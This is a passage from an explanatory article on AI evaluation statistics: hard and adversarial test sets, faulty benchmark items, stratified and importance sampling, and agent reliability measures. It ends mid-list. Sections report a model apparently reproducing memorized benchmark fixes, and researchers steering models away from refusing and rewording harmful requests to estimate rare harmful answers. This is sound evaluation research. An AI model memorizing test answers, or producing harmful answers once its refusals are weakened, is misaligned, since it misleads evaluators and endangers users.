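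The columns for single additions are more informative. The cat fact apparently had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, which amounts to three or four more wrong answers per 225 problems. But a student might take that question as a hint from the teacher, so it isn't really irrelevant. On a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 answered 175 after reasoning that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175". The more ambiguous clauses in GSM-NoOp could also be taken as relevant.

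Varying the number of distractors gives better evidence that they matter. Yang and colleagues did this with GSM-DC, a benchmark that builds each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. They found that a model's error rate rises roughly as a power of the number of distractors. If the power is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the distractors doubles the error rate. The power was higher for problems with more steps. Chance slips would not produce such a regular pattern. The distractors led models both to calculate the wrong quantities and to make more arithmetic mistakes.

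Distractors still had a large effect on small models in 2026, when *DAGGER* added them to maths problems in Bangla. Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set, while models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. The most damaging distractors gave numbers for other people or things in the story. Llama 3-8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, which the paper attributes to its low starting score of 26.4%. The low score can't be the whole explanation, because Llama lost only about an eighth of its right answers, while Qwen lost three quarters. These results don't show how the largest current models would do, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing to plainly irrelevant clauses in the rerun of GSM-NoOp.

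### Filtering a pool for failures

An evaluator can find hard cases instead of writing them, by collecting a large pool of items and keeping those that a model gets wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A this way from photographs on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. The researchers ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on the pool and deleted every image that the classifiers got right, along with any image for which either classifier gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs.

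*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that the final set held 7,500 images from 200 classes after people removed pictures that showed several objects. ResNet-50's low score on this set is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the images to produce it. It is more interesting that other classifiers, which were not used in the filtering, also did badly. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training on ten times as much data raised accuracy by less than 10%.

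AFLite, a filtering algorithm for text, tries to remove items that are easy to predict from superficial patterns. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter only test items:

1. Fine-tune a language model, called the adversary, on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
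2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Have the classifiers predict the answer to each test item, and work out the item's predictability, which is the share of those predictions that are right.
4. Remove the test items whose predictability reaches a set threshold, and remove the most predictable training items too.
5. Repeat with the remaining items until few are left to remove.

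They did this with 18 different adversaries. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test. Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. Guessing would score 33%.

### Writing questions against a live model

People can also write items while a model answers them. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019), workers wrote sentence pairs like those in MNLI, saw at once whether the model got them right, and had an incentive to write pairs it got wrong. *Adversarial NLI* repeated this for three rounds and trained each round's model on data from the previous ones, so the writers had to find new weaknesses. The target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large, a stronger model of the same kind, in the other two. Dynabench, a platform from 2021, made this a continuing process.

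Phang and colleagues tested ANLI on models trained only on ordinary sentence pairs. About half scored at chance on the first round, and only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance on the later rounds. Unlike filtering, human writing can produce situations that no existing pool contains. But it is expensive, so few such sets exist, and it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the particular target model.

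### What failing once shows

A model with a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 items will fail about 100 of them on any one run. Suppose an evaluator collects those 100 as a "hard set". The model scored 0% on them in that run, but it will score about 90% if it answers them again, and so will any equally skilled model. The model failed these items by chance, and they are no harder than the other 900.

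At the other extreme, the model may have no chance on 100 of the items and be certain of the rest. It will then score 0% on every run. More generally, if the model's chance of getting item i right is pᵢ, the item enters the hard set with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the model then gets it right on a rerun with probability pᵢ. The expected rerun score is approximately

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ(1 − pᵢ).

The top is the prediction noise added up over the items, and the bottom is the expected number of failures. In each row of the table, the model scores 90% on the full test:

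| Model's chance of success | Items failed on the recorded run | Score on those items on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 1,000 items | about 100 | 90% |
| 97.8% on 920 items, 0% on 80 | about 100 | 20% |
| 100% on 900 items, 0% on 100 | 100 | 0% |

The simplest remedy is to select the items on one run and score every model on another. Selecting items that the model fails several times works even better. With three failures required, a model with a 90% chance of answering each item correctly would have only about one item in 1,000 selected, while the model in the second row would have its 80 hopeless items selected and almost no others.

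Rerunning a model at temperature zero doesn't help, because it will mostly repeat its answers, both lucky and unlucky. In that case, the evaluator can use models outside the comparison to select items.

The bias reverses when researchers keep only the questions a model solved and then edit them. GSM-IC, for example, reported losses on problems that models had solved in their original form. If a model has a 90% chance on every question and its answers vary between runs, even an edit with no effect will seem to lower its score by 10 points. Researchers can correct for this by running the original questions again alongside the edited ones.

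### Is the set fair to its target?

A hard set built from one model's failures is unfair to that model, even when luck plays no part in the scores. Suppose models A and B each fail the same 100 of 1,000 items on every run, with no overlap between A's failures and B's. They are equally accurate, but on a set built from A's failures, A would score 0% and B 100%. On a set built from both models' failures, each would score 50%.

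Phang and colleagues found this kind of bias when they filtered a test with a model and then evaluated a separately trained version of the same model. Every model tested this way fell several places in the ranking except the weakest, which were already at the bottom and did not rise. On the later rounds of ANLI, RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. The version they tested was not the one that the item writers had tried to fool, so a single unlucky run cannot explain the score. Models that start from the same pretraining evidently share weaknesses, so an evaluator who selects items with an outside model should check that it isn't closely related to any model being compared.

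The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, probably in part by chance. With the strongest adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, a similar set of sentence pairs, so models next to each other in the ranking were about half a point apart on average. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and many neighbours would swap places on a fresh sample.

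One defense of these sets is that they are harder for every model, not only for the models they were built to fool. On AdversarialQA, a reading test that people wrote to fool three different models, stronger models still generally did better than weaker ones. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* defends ImageNet-A by arguing that filtering removes images a model can classify from simple misleading cues, and that the remaining images also fool models that weren't used to select them.

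This is a good defence of using hard sets to find failures to study. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier ever mistakes a dragonfly for something else doesn't need the set to be fair. The defence is weaker for using hard sets to rank models, and Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty by the target model's own score. They suggest filtering with several different models, which should reduce the bias but takes more computation. This filtering also doesn't remove items with wrong answer keys, because every model fails them.

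### Hard sets collect faulty items

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty, so that even a perfect answer to them counts as wrong. If a model gets a share a of the sound items right, and f is the share of faulty items, the faulty share of its failures is

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

As a model improves, the share of its failures that come from faulty items rises, even though the benchmark hasn't changed. The share is 12% for a model that gets 60% of the sound items right, 34% for one that gets 90% right, and 72% for one that gets 98% right.

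AFLite shows the same tendency. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority label became the official answer. The stronger the adversary, the less those people had agreed about the items that survived the filter. Some of these items may be mislabelled, but others may be ambiguous or easy to get wrong. If the vote was three to two, a sixth person with the same odds of choosing each answer would match the official one only about 60% of the time. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict how people's answers are split.

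The clearest recent example is an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a description of a real bug and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

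In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

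The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems found to be flawed are 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, so a ceiling set by the tests may partly explain why the best scores recently rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

Solving a faulty test item can be a sign that a model has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A model with no memory of the real fix would have been unlikely to add that parameter.

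Hard items can also be faulty before any model has selected them. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written by experts and published by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and the revision of 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This percentage covers the whole benchmark, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%.

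| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Problems in the hardest tier were no more likely to contain errors than the rest, but Epoch removed 14% of them and less than 2% of the others. Perhaps mistakes in research-level problems are harder to fix.

### Audits and human baselines

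Checking items before release helps, but it misses many faults. SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 audit in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit found more faults because it concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing and had more people review each one.

An audit of only the problems a model failed is biased. It finds faults that lower scores but misses faults that raise them, such as tests that accept a broken fix, so correcting what it finds can only raise scores. A fairer audit would also include some problems the model passed, without telling the reviewers which were which. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", a reasonable warning even for readers who care only about problems that models solve.

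A human baseline limits how much of a model's failure faulty items can explain. If careful people score 90% on a hard set, at most about 10% of the items can be unanswerable or wrongly marked. A model that scores 40% must then be failing many sound items. The people need the same information as the model and enough time, or their mistakes will make the set look more faulty than it is. Human baselines work well for reading tests and puzzles, but a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. For problems like these, the best available check may be to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the official answer.

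### How long hard sets stay hard

Cases chosen to be hard for current models can become easy for later ones. *Adversarial NLI* estimates that models took about 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST's handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* reports that SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, was hard for most models when its makers filtered it, but BERT "solved" it soon afterwards.

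In ARC-AGI-2, a more recent case, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Leading models scored 3.0% in May 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026.

The rise is too large to be due to chance, and guessing can't explain it because each answer is a whole grid. The result also limits how many of the puzzles can be faulty, unless models learned the official answers. AI systems could acquire whatever the models of 2025 lacked, so the 3.0% was not evidence of a permanent limit.

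It is less clear what the newer models have learned. The puzzles are meant to test whether a solver can pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A developer could raise the score by improving that ability, or by training the model on many similar grid puzzles until few of the rules were unfamiliar, which would give it a real but narrower skill. As with GSM1k, new puzzles from the same makers would not show which of these had happened. An evaluator would have to test the same ability without the grids, for instance by asking the model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few recorded matches.

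## Estimating failure rates from a test enriched with hard cases

An enriched test, which has a larger share of hard cases than real use, can reveal a weakness, but its raw score doesn't predict how often a model will fail in use. Suppose hard cases make up 1% of cases in use, and a model fails 30% of them and 0.1% of the rest. On a test with 150 hard and 150 ordinary cases, the model will fail about 45 cases, or 15%. In use, it will fail about one case in 250, or 0.4%.

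The raw score can also rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that fails 10% of hard cases and 1% of ordinary ones will fail only 5.5% of the enriched test, so it looks nearly three times as reliable as the first. But in use it will fail 1.09% of cases, nearly three times the first model's rate.

### Weighting by share of use

The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the cases into strata, which are subgroups with known shares of real use. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of use and the model fails a share p_h of it, the overall failure rate is

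p = Σ W_h p_h.

For the first model, this is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.40%. The evaluator doesn't know the true rates, so the estimate uses the x_h failures observed among the n_h test cases from each stratum:

p̂ = Σ W_h (x_h/n_h).

With 45 failures in 150 hard cases and none in 150 ordinary ones, the estimate is 0.30%. The formula is right on average for any split, as long as the test cases from each stratum are a random sample of that stratum as it occurs in use. Hard cases that an evaluator kept because the model had failed them are not a random sample, and would make p_h too high.

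The evaluator samples the strata separately, so their variances add up, and the standard error is

SE = √(Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h).

The table compares four ways to spend 300 test cases on the first model. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Expected failures on hard cases | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, hard-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, about 3 hard cases | 0.9 | 0.36 | about 26 |
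| 150 hard, 150 ordinary | 45 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| 38 hard, 262 ordinary | 11 | 0.21 | 7.4 |
| 300 hard | 90 | no estimate | 2.6 |

The random sample has a 30% chance of containing no failures (0.996³⁰⁰). The even split exposes the weakness immediately and estimates the overall rate more precisely.

### Finding a weakness or estimating a rate

The best split for estimating the overall rate has only 38 hard cases. If a_h stands for W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), each stratum contributes a_h²/n_h to the variance, and adding one case to a stratum lowers its contribution by about a_h²/n_h². At the best split, this reduction must be the same for every stratum, because otherwise moving a case from one stratum to another would lower the variance. The number of cases in each stratum should therefore be proportional to a_h, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here a_h is 0.0046 for hard cases and 0.0313 for ordinary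 ones, so hard cases should make up 13% of the test. An error in the hard-case rate has little effect on the overall estimate because the formula multiplies it by 0.01.

An evaluator who just wants to find a failure should test only hard cases. The first failure will come after 3.3 cases on average, compared with 250 for random sampling, which makes the search 75 times as fast. Hard cases help much less with estimating the failure rate. A random sample would need about 930 cases to match the precision of the best split of 300 cases, a threefold speed-up.

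The best split also depends on how much harm a failure does. To estimate average harm instead of the failure rate, the evaluator can multiply each a_h by the harm a failure in that stratum does. If a failure on a hard case did 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, the best split would have about 281 hard cases.

Estimates from the even split are also skewed, which the standard error of 0.26 points does not show. About 86% of the time, the 150 ordinary cases include no failures and the estimate is close to 0.30%, which is too low. Otherwise, each ordinary failure adds 0.66 points, making the estimate more than twice the true rate. An evaluator who sees no ordinary failures and puts the observed rates into the standard error formula gets a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.37%. This interval excludes the true rate because the formula treats the ordinary failure rate as zero.

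### What zero failures can rule out

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n cases with no failures, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If none of the 150 ordinary cases fails, the upper limit on their failure rate is 2%. Adding the 0.30% from the hard cases gives an upper limit of roughly 2.3% on the overall rate. A random sample of 300 with no failures would give a limit of 1%. The enriched test is better at exposing the weakness but worse at ruling out a high overall rate, because it contains fewer ordinary cases.

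Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to automated vehicles. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of driving a mile without a fatal failure, then n such miles establish that reliability with confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ.

Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the rule of three, that rules out only death rates more than about 200 times the human rate.

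Estimating the rate takes even longer. If deaths occur independently, the relative error depends only on how many are counted, and a 95% interval of ±20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are around 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would show that a car causes injuries no more often than human drivers do.

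Engineers also know more about a car than its mileage. A post on a safety engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues for asking how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a car is ten times as safe as human drivers and a 10% chance that it is only as safe. Ten million miles without a death would raise the 90% to 91%, and 275 million would raise it to 99%. Most of that final confidence comes from the initial 90%, which the engineers would still have to justify. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

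A count of zero failures also depends on how well the evaluator detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long.

### Importance sampling

Two strata are a crude description of difficulty. Importance sampling allows every possible case to have its own chance of entering the test. If case x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, and cᵢ is 1 when the model fails the i-th test case and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

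p̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] cᵢ.

If a case is 50 times as common in the test as in use, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every case the model could fail in use has some chance of entering the test. But the evaluator has to know where failures are likely before choosing q, and a model that rarely fails provides few examples to learn from.

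*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used the failures of weaker versions of an agent to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. It tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over, which happened about once in 110,000 attempts. Earlier versions had failed far more often during training, so the researchers trained a neural network on those failures to make the predictions.

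They searched for a failure by drawing many starting conditions at random, running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the agent failed. They estimated the failure rate by keeping each random starting condition with a probability that rose with the square root of its predicted risk, then weighting the failures to correct for the uneven sampling. The square root appears for much the same reason as in Neyman allocation, since √(p(1 − p)) is close to √p when p is small.

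The table gives the number of runs needed. The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
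| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

As in the example with 300 cases, adding hard cases helps far more with finding a failure than with estimating the failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in roughly the right proportion.

The researchers also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. By the end of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so those results gave no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

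The method assumes that the final agent fails in situations like those where earlier versions failed. When Uesato and colleagues reran the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, one of the five humanoid agents passed them all, although it could still fall from others. If the predictor rates a dangerous situation as safe, the test will rarely include it, and a small test will usually underestimate the failure rate. The researchers suggest also running a random test and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but a danger that the predictor rates as safe will still go undetected if it is too rare for the random test to find.

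### Adversarial traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to traffic. The cars around the automated vehicle normally follow a model of human drivers built from recorded driving. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each manoeuvre has a ratio, its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test, and the weight for a drive is the product of these ratios. If human drivers would cut in at a given moment one time in 10,000 and the test raises that to one in ten, the cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001.

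Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a network because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. In one experiment, the researchers discarded the 99.3% of moments with no real risk of a crash and joined the rest together, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

In simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of tests in adversarial traffic, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million in natural traffic. Getting a 90% interval of ±30% around the natural crash rate took an average of 91,000 adversarial tests, compared with 190 million natural ones, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre drives, the speed-up was about 940 times. These counts exclude training the network, but the same network worked on a second vehicle model without retraining, with a speed-up of around 1,000 times.

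Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks, where its software reacted to simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many.

The simulation result is better supported than the track result. In simulation, the researchers could compare their estimate with 234 million natural tests. At the measured rate, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark has a 95% margin of roughly a third, and the figures for each type of crash are even less certain. The track tests had no benchmark. The claimed precision there comes from the same 156 or 117 tests as the estimate, so it can't account for any kind of crash that didn't occur in them.

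A test with more crashes can give a worse estimate of the crash rate. In an alternative training method, the researchers let the network collect its own training data as it improved. Crashes became much more common in training, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate, presumably because it concentrated on some kinds of crash and included too few of others.

### When one case dominates

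Such neglect matters because a crash of a kind that the adversarial traffic made no more common would have a weight of about 1. In their main simulation, Feng and colleagues ran 3.15 million adversarial tests, with about 10,000 crashes. For the estimate to match the natural rate, the weights of all those crashes have to add up to only about 0.5, so a single neglected crash would count twice as much as all the others together.

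Suppose that a quarter of all crashes in natural traffic were of this kind. About 88% of the time, none would occur in the 3.15 million tests, and the estimate would be a quarter too low. The rest of the time, at least one would occur, and the estimate would be nearly three times the true rate or more. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single run would be well off in either case.

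An evaluator can check how much of the total comes from the largest weight. If one case supplies most of it, the estimate is little better than one based on a single case. However, the check only detects this problem in runs where the heavy case turned up. In the other 88%, the weights would all look small and the standard error would look reassuring.

The adversarial traffic also covers only some of the dangers on a road. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. The crash rate therefore applies only to the conditions the tests represent.

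### Rare answers from language models

A language model may meet billions of queries in use, far more than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast the worst of them from a small sample. Even a model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may comply once in thousands of attempts, so each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. Their method works as follows:

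1. Measure this probability p for every query in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line puts the probability p at 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. The value of −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts the current value by another quarter, which gives 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but only far enough into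 the tail.

Researchers, mostly at Anthropic, had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tested four models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

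But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but a developer who wants to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-thousand failure needs more accurate forecasts. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it.

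Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. Measuring the chance of any harmful answer normally takes many samples per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

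If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, the weights become erratic. To prevent this, the researchers blended the two models' word probabilities, and could also switch back to the original model after the first part of an answer. They then matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

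For this comparison, the researchers used 10,000 ordinary samples per query as the benchmark and left out queries whose samples contained no harmful answers. A query with a true one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer would be left out 37% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about estimates near that level, and almost no evidence about much smaller ones.

Errors by the automated judge also matter more for rare events. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of 313 harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with one answer per request to 74% with 10,000. But a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. Having people check a sample of the flagged answers would show how much of the 74%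 is real.

### Unknown shares and missing strata

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15% for the most dangerous rewording. The lower figure is far too small to check, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. However, ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples. The failure rate in use therefore depends on how often people choose each wording, which a developer may not know before release.

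In the example with 300 cases, suppose that hard cases make up 2% of use instead of the assumed 1%. The true failure rate is then 0.70%, not 0.40%, and adding test cases will not correct the estimate. The share is often easy to check, because the evaluator only has to sort real cases into strata and doesn't need to test the model on them. In a random sample of 1,000 logged cases, the share of hard ones would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which adds only about 0.09 points of error to the estimated overall failure rate. If no log exists, the evaluator can report the failure rate for several plausible shares.

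The mix of queries can also change after release. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it. Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on "unseen" queries by randomly dividing 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups. Unless they kept all the rewordings of a request together, most of the unseen queries were new versions of requests already in the sample, which are an easier test than new kinds of request.

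The test can also miss a stratum that nobody thought of. Suppose the model always fails on one type of ordinary case, which makes up one in 1,000 ordinary cases and accounts for their whole 0.1% failure rate. If the evaluator draws 150 ordinary cases at random, the overall estimate is still right on average, but the evaluator will usually not learn that the type exists. If the evaluator writes the ordinary cases by hand and never imagines this type, the test will not include it, and no weighting can correct for the omission.

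## Repeated runs and changed environments for AI agents

Tests of AI agents give the model tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's database. In a typical test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent handles customer service requests for an online shop or an airline. It chats with a customer played by another language model, looks up orders or bookings, and has to follow the company's written policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for, such as the size of a refund.

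Agent tests have problems that single-question tests mostly avoid. Each task takes a lot of work to write and check, so there are few of them. τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With 50 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Each run is long, which makes repeats expensive. An agent can sometimes pass the automated check without doing what the designers wanted. The score also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools.

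### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose a variable agent has a 70% chance of solving each task, while a steady agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never the rest. Both average 70%, but the variable agent's errors are all prediction noise. An evaluator has to run each task several times to tell the two agents apart.

If an agent solves task t with probability p_t, and there are T tasks, its chance of succeeding on at least one of k runs, averaged over tasks, is

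pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − p_t)ᵏ],

and its chance of succeeding on all k runs is

pass^k = (1/T) Σ p_tᵏ.

| | One run | At least one of four runs | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable agent | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Steady agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run a coding agent four times and keep whichever program works, so pass@k is the relevant measure and the variable agent is better. An airline can't do the same with an agent that issues refunds, because each run may send the customer money. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for cases like this, where the same request should get the right result every time.

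The true probabilities are unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate both measures from recorded runs. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k), and pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds on six runs out of eight and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. Only two runs failed, so every choice contains at least one success and pass@4 is 100%.

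Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but the result is too high on average. If an agent solves a task half the time, two runs will both succeed 25% of the time. The observed rate after two runs will be 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time. The squared rate therefore averages 37.5%, while the formula above averages the correct 25%.

### How reliable are agents?

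In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single run but fewer than 25% on all eight runs. An agent with a 61.2% chance of solving any task on each run would have solved about 2% on all eight (0.612⁸), while an agent that solved the same tasks every time would have solved 61.2%. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

Some of that variation came from the simulated customer, which ran at temperature 1 while the agent ran at temperature 0, so the customer worded the same request differently each time. Real customers do this too, so the test should include this variation, but a low pass^8 doesn't show that the agent would behave differently in identical conversations.

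In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran every task five times on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web and handling files. The other was the airline half of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

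Every model tested had low consistency. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but an overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and self-assessment, improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Their measure of consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²,

where p̂_t is the share of runs on task t that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. With unlimited runs, the variable agent would score 0.16 and the steady agent 1. With five runs, the variable agent would score about 0.33 on average, because a few runs often agree by luck. The low scores in the study are therefore, if anything, too generous.

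A model that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on this measure, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Consistent failure by the smaller models could also explain some of it, and the researchers give that explanation for some models' higher consistency on GAIA's hardest questions. C isn't quite independent of accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures that way. An agent that averages 95% can't score below 0.81, and neither can one that averages 5%. Pass^k is more useful for judging whether an agent can be trusted with a task because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

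Unreliable agents would be easier to use if they could flag their likely failures for a person to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, their ratings were no better than older models' at separating successes from failures, and some of the newest models did worse.

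### Faults, new formats and rephrased requests

An evaluator can also change the agent's surroundings between runs. Rabanser and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for instance by returning an error.
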